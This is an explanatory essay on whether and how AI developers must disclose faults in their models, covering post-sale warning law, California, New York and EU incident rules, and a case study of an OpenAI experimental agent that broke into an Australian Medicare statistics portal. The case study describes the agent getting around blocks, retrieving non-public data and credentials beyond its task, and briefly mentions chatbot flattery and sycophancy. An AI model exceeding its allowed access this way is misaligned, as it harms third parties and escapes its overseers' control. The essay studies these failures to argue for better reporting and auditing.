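US product liability law has an older answer to what a maker owes people who already have its product. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* makes a seller liable for harm if it failed to warn after the sale when a reasonable person in its position would have done so. A reasonable person would warn if four conditions hold:

- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
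- It can identify the people at risk and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of it.
- It can reach them with a warning that they can act on.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The home insurer's assistant quotes an outdated flood limit in long chats. In May, before anyone at the company has noticed, the insurer has no duty to warn customers unless it should have tested long chats. After the clerk reports the error in June, the duty begins at the latest when the engineers reproduce it. The insurer has its customers' addresses, the customers can check their policies, and an email costs very little compared with an uninsured flood.

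Repairing the assistant does not end this duty. A customer who chose too little cover in May because of the wrong figure still has too little in July, after the assistant has been corrected, and only a warning helps that customer. Similarly, an AI developer that returns to an earlier model protects future users, but people who already acted on the bad advice may never find out that it was bad.

The duty fits some AI products better than others. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers supplies it again every day, so the ordinary duty to warn may already cover new conversations. Section 10 would then matter mainly for past ones. A developer that has published a model's weights often can't identify the people who run copies. It could post a notice where they downloaded the model, but many of them would never see it.

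Because the duty to warn covers risks a seller "reasonably should know" about, a seller can't always avoid it by not looking. Still, according to the commentary on section 10, most duties to warn after sale arise when new information reaches the seller. The rule is stricter for makers of prescription drugs, because courts have traditionally required them to keep testing and monitoring after sale to discover risks. Unspecified behavior is a good argument for treating chatbots like drugs. The makers of both can't work out every effect in advance, and some effects appear only when very large numbers of people use the product. Courts have not settled whether to accept that argument, and some states do not recognize a general duty to warn after sale.

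### What AI laws require

Legislators have begun to require disclosure from the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, which closely follows SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice explains how providers of the most capable models can meet them.

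| Duty | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: transparency report | The public | Releasing a new or substantially modified model | On or before release |
| California: incident report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Discovering a "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if somebody is in imminent danger |
| New York: incident report | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Determining that such an incident occurred | 72 hours |
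| EU code: incident report | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Becoming aware that the model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

Each incident duty begins only when the developer knows of an incident, so none directly covers behavior the developer has not detected. But a law can also require developers to look for such behavior.

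California requires limited disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize the results when they release a model. The developers write the framework themselves. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that encourages users to kill themselves does not fit that definition, even if it does so with thousands of people, because each case is a separate incident. New York takes much the same approach.

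The EU asks for more. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them. Companies that sign the code also commit to open-ended testing to identify unexpected behaviors, the closest any of these rules comes to addressing unspecified behavior. But this testing is meant to assess large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, and Meta refused to sign.

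The definitions would produce odd results for the behaviors already described. If GPT-4o's flattery contributed to a death, the EU code would call for a report within 10 days of OpenAI learning that the model was involved, while California's law would probably not require one. None of these laws would have required OpenAI to disclose the goblins, which seems right.

Who receives a disclosure also matters. California exempts its incident reports from public records requests, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027. That may encourage frank reports, but people using a faulty model won't learn about the fault that way. The EU's law also requires providers to describe their models' capabilities and limitations to businesses that build on them. Those businesses could pass on warnings, but only about faults the provider has found.

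### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website in 2026 shows how long news of a discovery can take to reach others. According to a company statement carried by IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI was running an internal test of an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The model was asked about government spending per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria, and OpenAI expected it to answer from published statistics. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

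The chronology comes mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on November 23. Times are Australian.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 (June 18 in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data. |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing billions of earlier runs. |
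| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address that receives security tips from the public. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare. |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's staff find the email during a daily check. |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness, rate its impact as low and take the portal offline. |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach. |
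| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it. |
| September 28 | OpenAI apologizes in OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). |
| October 6 | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, tells a parliamentary inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough". |

For about 55 days, nobody at OpenAI knew what the agent had done, so the company could not have disclosed it. After its security team found out, the Australian government remained unaware for at least 29 more days, a delay that the company's ignorance does not explain.

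OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. In the email it finally sent, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this eight days later. OpenAI's statement of September 28, however, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The company may have used "credentials" in different senses, but after a month of checking, it still sent a notice that the recipients could not rely on.

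Kwon drew a similar lesson at the hearing. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before it spoke to anyone, and had since learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said staff chose the inbox because they saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports. Under its new practice, which includes real-time monitoring of its training runs, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

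Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the breach's impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and investigators have found no sign that the agent reached anyone's medical records. Albanese was angrier that the agent got around the blocks it met and that OpenAI took so long to tell him.

None of the AI laws in the previous table clearly covered this incident. Nobody died, the damage was far below California's threshold, and the EU's rules concern models on the European market, where this one was not available. OpenAI's own framework, published six days after the email, might not have helped. The Medicare breach was not among its six reports, and a case that involves notifying an outsider may go on the framework's track without a deadline. On September 18 an employee of the responsible minister's office read about the framework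 in the news and emailed Services Australia to ask which category the breach fell into. The government still did not know whether OpenAI was about to make the breach public.

### Warnings that people can't use

A warning can be prompt and accurate and still change nothing. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines how drivers relied on Tesla's driver-assistance software. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars because the software's controls might not prevent misuse. The recall was a software update with more prominent alerts. Drivers could choose whether to read a written summary, and videos suggest that the instructions were easy to ignore.

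Better knowledge might not have helped those drivers much. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the software in 2016 and reported that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls, which he said he knew was not a recommended use. The driver in the first fatal US crash involving the software, a few weeks later, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

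A chatbot's standing notice that it can make mistakes has the same weakness, because it applies to every answer and so gives no reason to distrust any particular one. Developers could instead give each piece of information to people who can act on it. A hospital told that a model gives in to mistaken patients can decide not to use it, while a patient mostly needs the chatbot to suggest calling a doctor when it matters.

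This also reduces overload. Airline pilots do not read the FAA's safety assessments, and chatbot users have no more reason to read a system card of several hundred pages. But somebody has to receive each notice and recognize its importance. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tips from the public, and the company has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents with its agents. If every developer sent such notices, the recipients would need a way to sort them.

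Publishing a fault can also help people exploit it. The Australian case suggests taking the vulnerable system offline before telling the public. The agency took its portal offline on September 15, nine days before the public heard of the weakness. Its security chief had wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. That would be reasonable for a few days, but the agreement would need an end date, because a government embarrassed by its old software could use it to stay silent indefinitely. Disclosing sycophancy is much less dangerous, because anyone can already flatter a chatbot into agreeing with them, and the developer can publish how often it happens and under what conditions without giving the exact wording that works best.

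### The incentive not to look

If only knowledge creates a duty to disclose, a developer can avoid the duty by not examining its records. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went back through its records after the Hugging Face attack. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach if the company hadn't emailed. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialized processors to review 50 petabytes of data, and the review led to a parliamentary inquiry and a possible criminal investigation.

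A simplified calculation shows why a developer can have a financial incentive not to test. Suppose that a test costs $1 million and a model has a 30% chance of a serious fault, which the test would find. Once the developer knows of the fault, repairs, warnings, lost business and lawsuits cost it $20 million. If it doesn't test, the fault has a 20% chance of surfacing and would then cost $50 million. Testing costs the developer 1 + 0.3 × 20 = $7 million on average, and not testing costs 0.3 × 0.2 × 50 = $3 million.

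| Rule | Expected cost of testing | Expected cost of not testing |
|---|---|---|
| Only knowledge creates a duty | $7 million | $3 million |
| The law requires the test and fines developers $5 million for skipping it | $7 million | $8 million |
| Outside auditors raise the chance that the fault surfaces from 20% to 60% | $7 million | $9 million |
| Protection for prompt reports cuts the cost of a fault the developer finds from $20 million to $5 million | $2.5 million | $3 million |

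The calculation leaves out harm to users, which is the reason to want the test. Its figures are invented, but each remedy changes a different one.

Mandatory testing is the easiest to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a test took place. It works well for known faults such as sycophancy but poorly for faults nobody has listed. Drawing on the 737 MAX and other disasters, Barkett and colleagues warn that an organization can complete every required safety process and still drift toward failure, because people start to treat a passed test as proof of safety. Open-ended testing, as in the EU's code, partly addresses this, but a regulator can't easily tell a determined search from a token one.

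An outside auditor has less reason than the developer to avoid finding problems. Barkett and colleagues propose evaluators who don't depend on developers for access or money and who can publish what they find. They base this on the NTSB, which investigates independently of both the FAA and the industry. Auditors would need more than chat access, since in Anthropic's auditing game the only team that failed was the one without the weights and training data. Developers will object that this exposes trade secrets, but auditors can agree to keep how a model works confidential and still publish what it does.

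Aviation also protects people who report their own mistakes. Pilots and others can send confidential accounts to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. If a pilot reports within 10 days and the violation was neither deliberate nor criminal, the FAA generally imposes no penalty. A statute reproduced by GovInfo protects companies by barring the FAA, with some exceptions, from publishing safety information it receives voluntarily.

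Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar no-fault system for AI. The protection should cover developers that report within days of a discovery, but not those that report after four months or after a journalist calls. It should reduce fines and punitive damages but not compensation, because a family's loss is the same however promptly the developer reports. Since developers would still owe compensation, the protected cost in the table would be higher than $5 million, and protection alone might no longer make testing the cheaper choice. It would then have to be combined with required tests or audits.

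OpenAI and Anthropic accepted part of this at the Sydney hearing, where both said they would welcome mandatory reporting of AI incidents, which the Australian government is considering. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now checking its agents' tests back to November 2025. Mandatory reporting by itself would not remove the incentive in the first row of the table, and could strengthen it, because companies would have to report every incident they discovered.

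Existing liability law does give developers some incentive to look for problems, because the EU's development-risk defense and the American "should have known" standard both count against a developer that didn't look. But both rules apply only in court, years later, and only if someone has been hurt and has traced the injury to the model.

A more modest rule would require developers to disclose how hard they looked. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorized activity on the government's systems. That is much more informative than a statement that Anthropic knows of no such cases, which could be true even if the company had never checked. It would be more useful still if Anthropic also disclosed the share of all transcripts it reviewed, the method it used and the proportion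 of planted examples the method caught.
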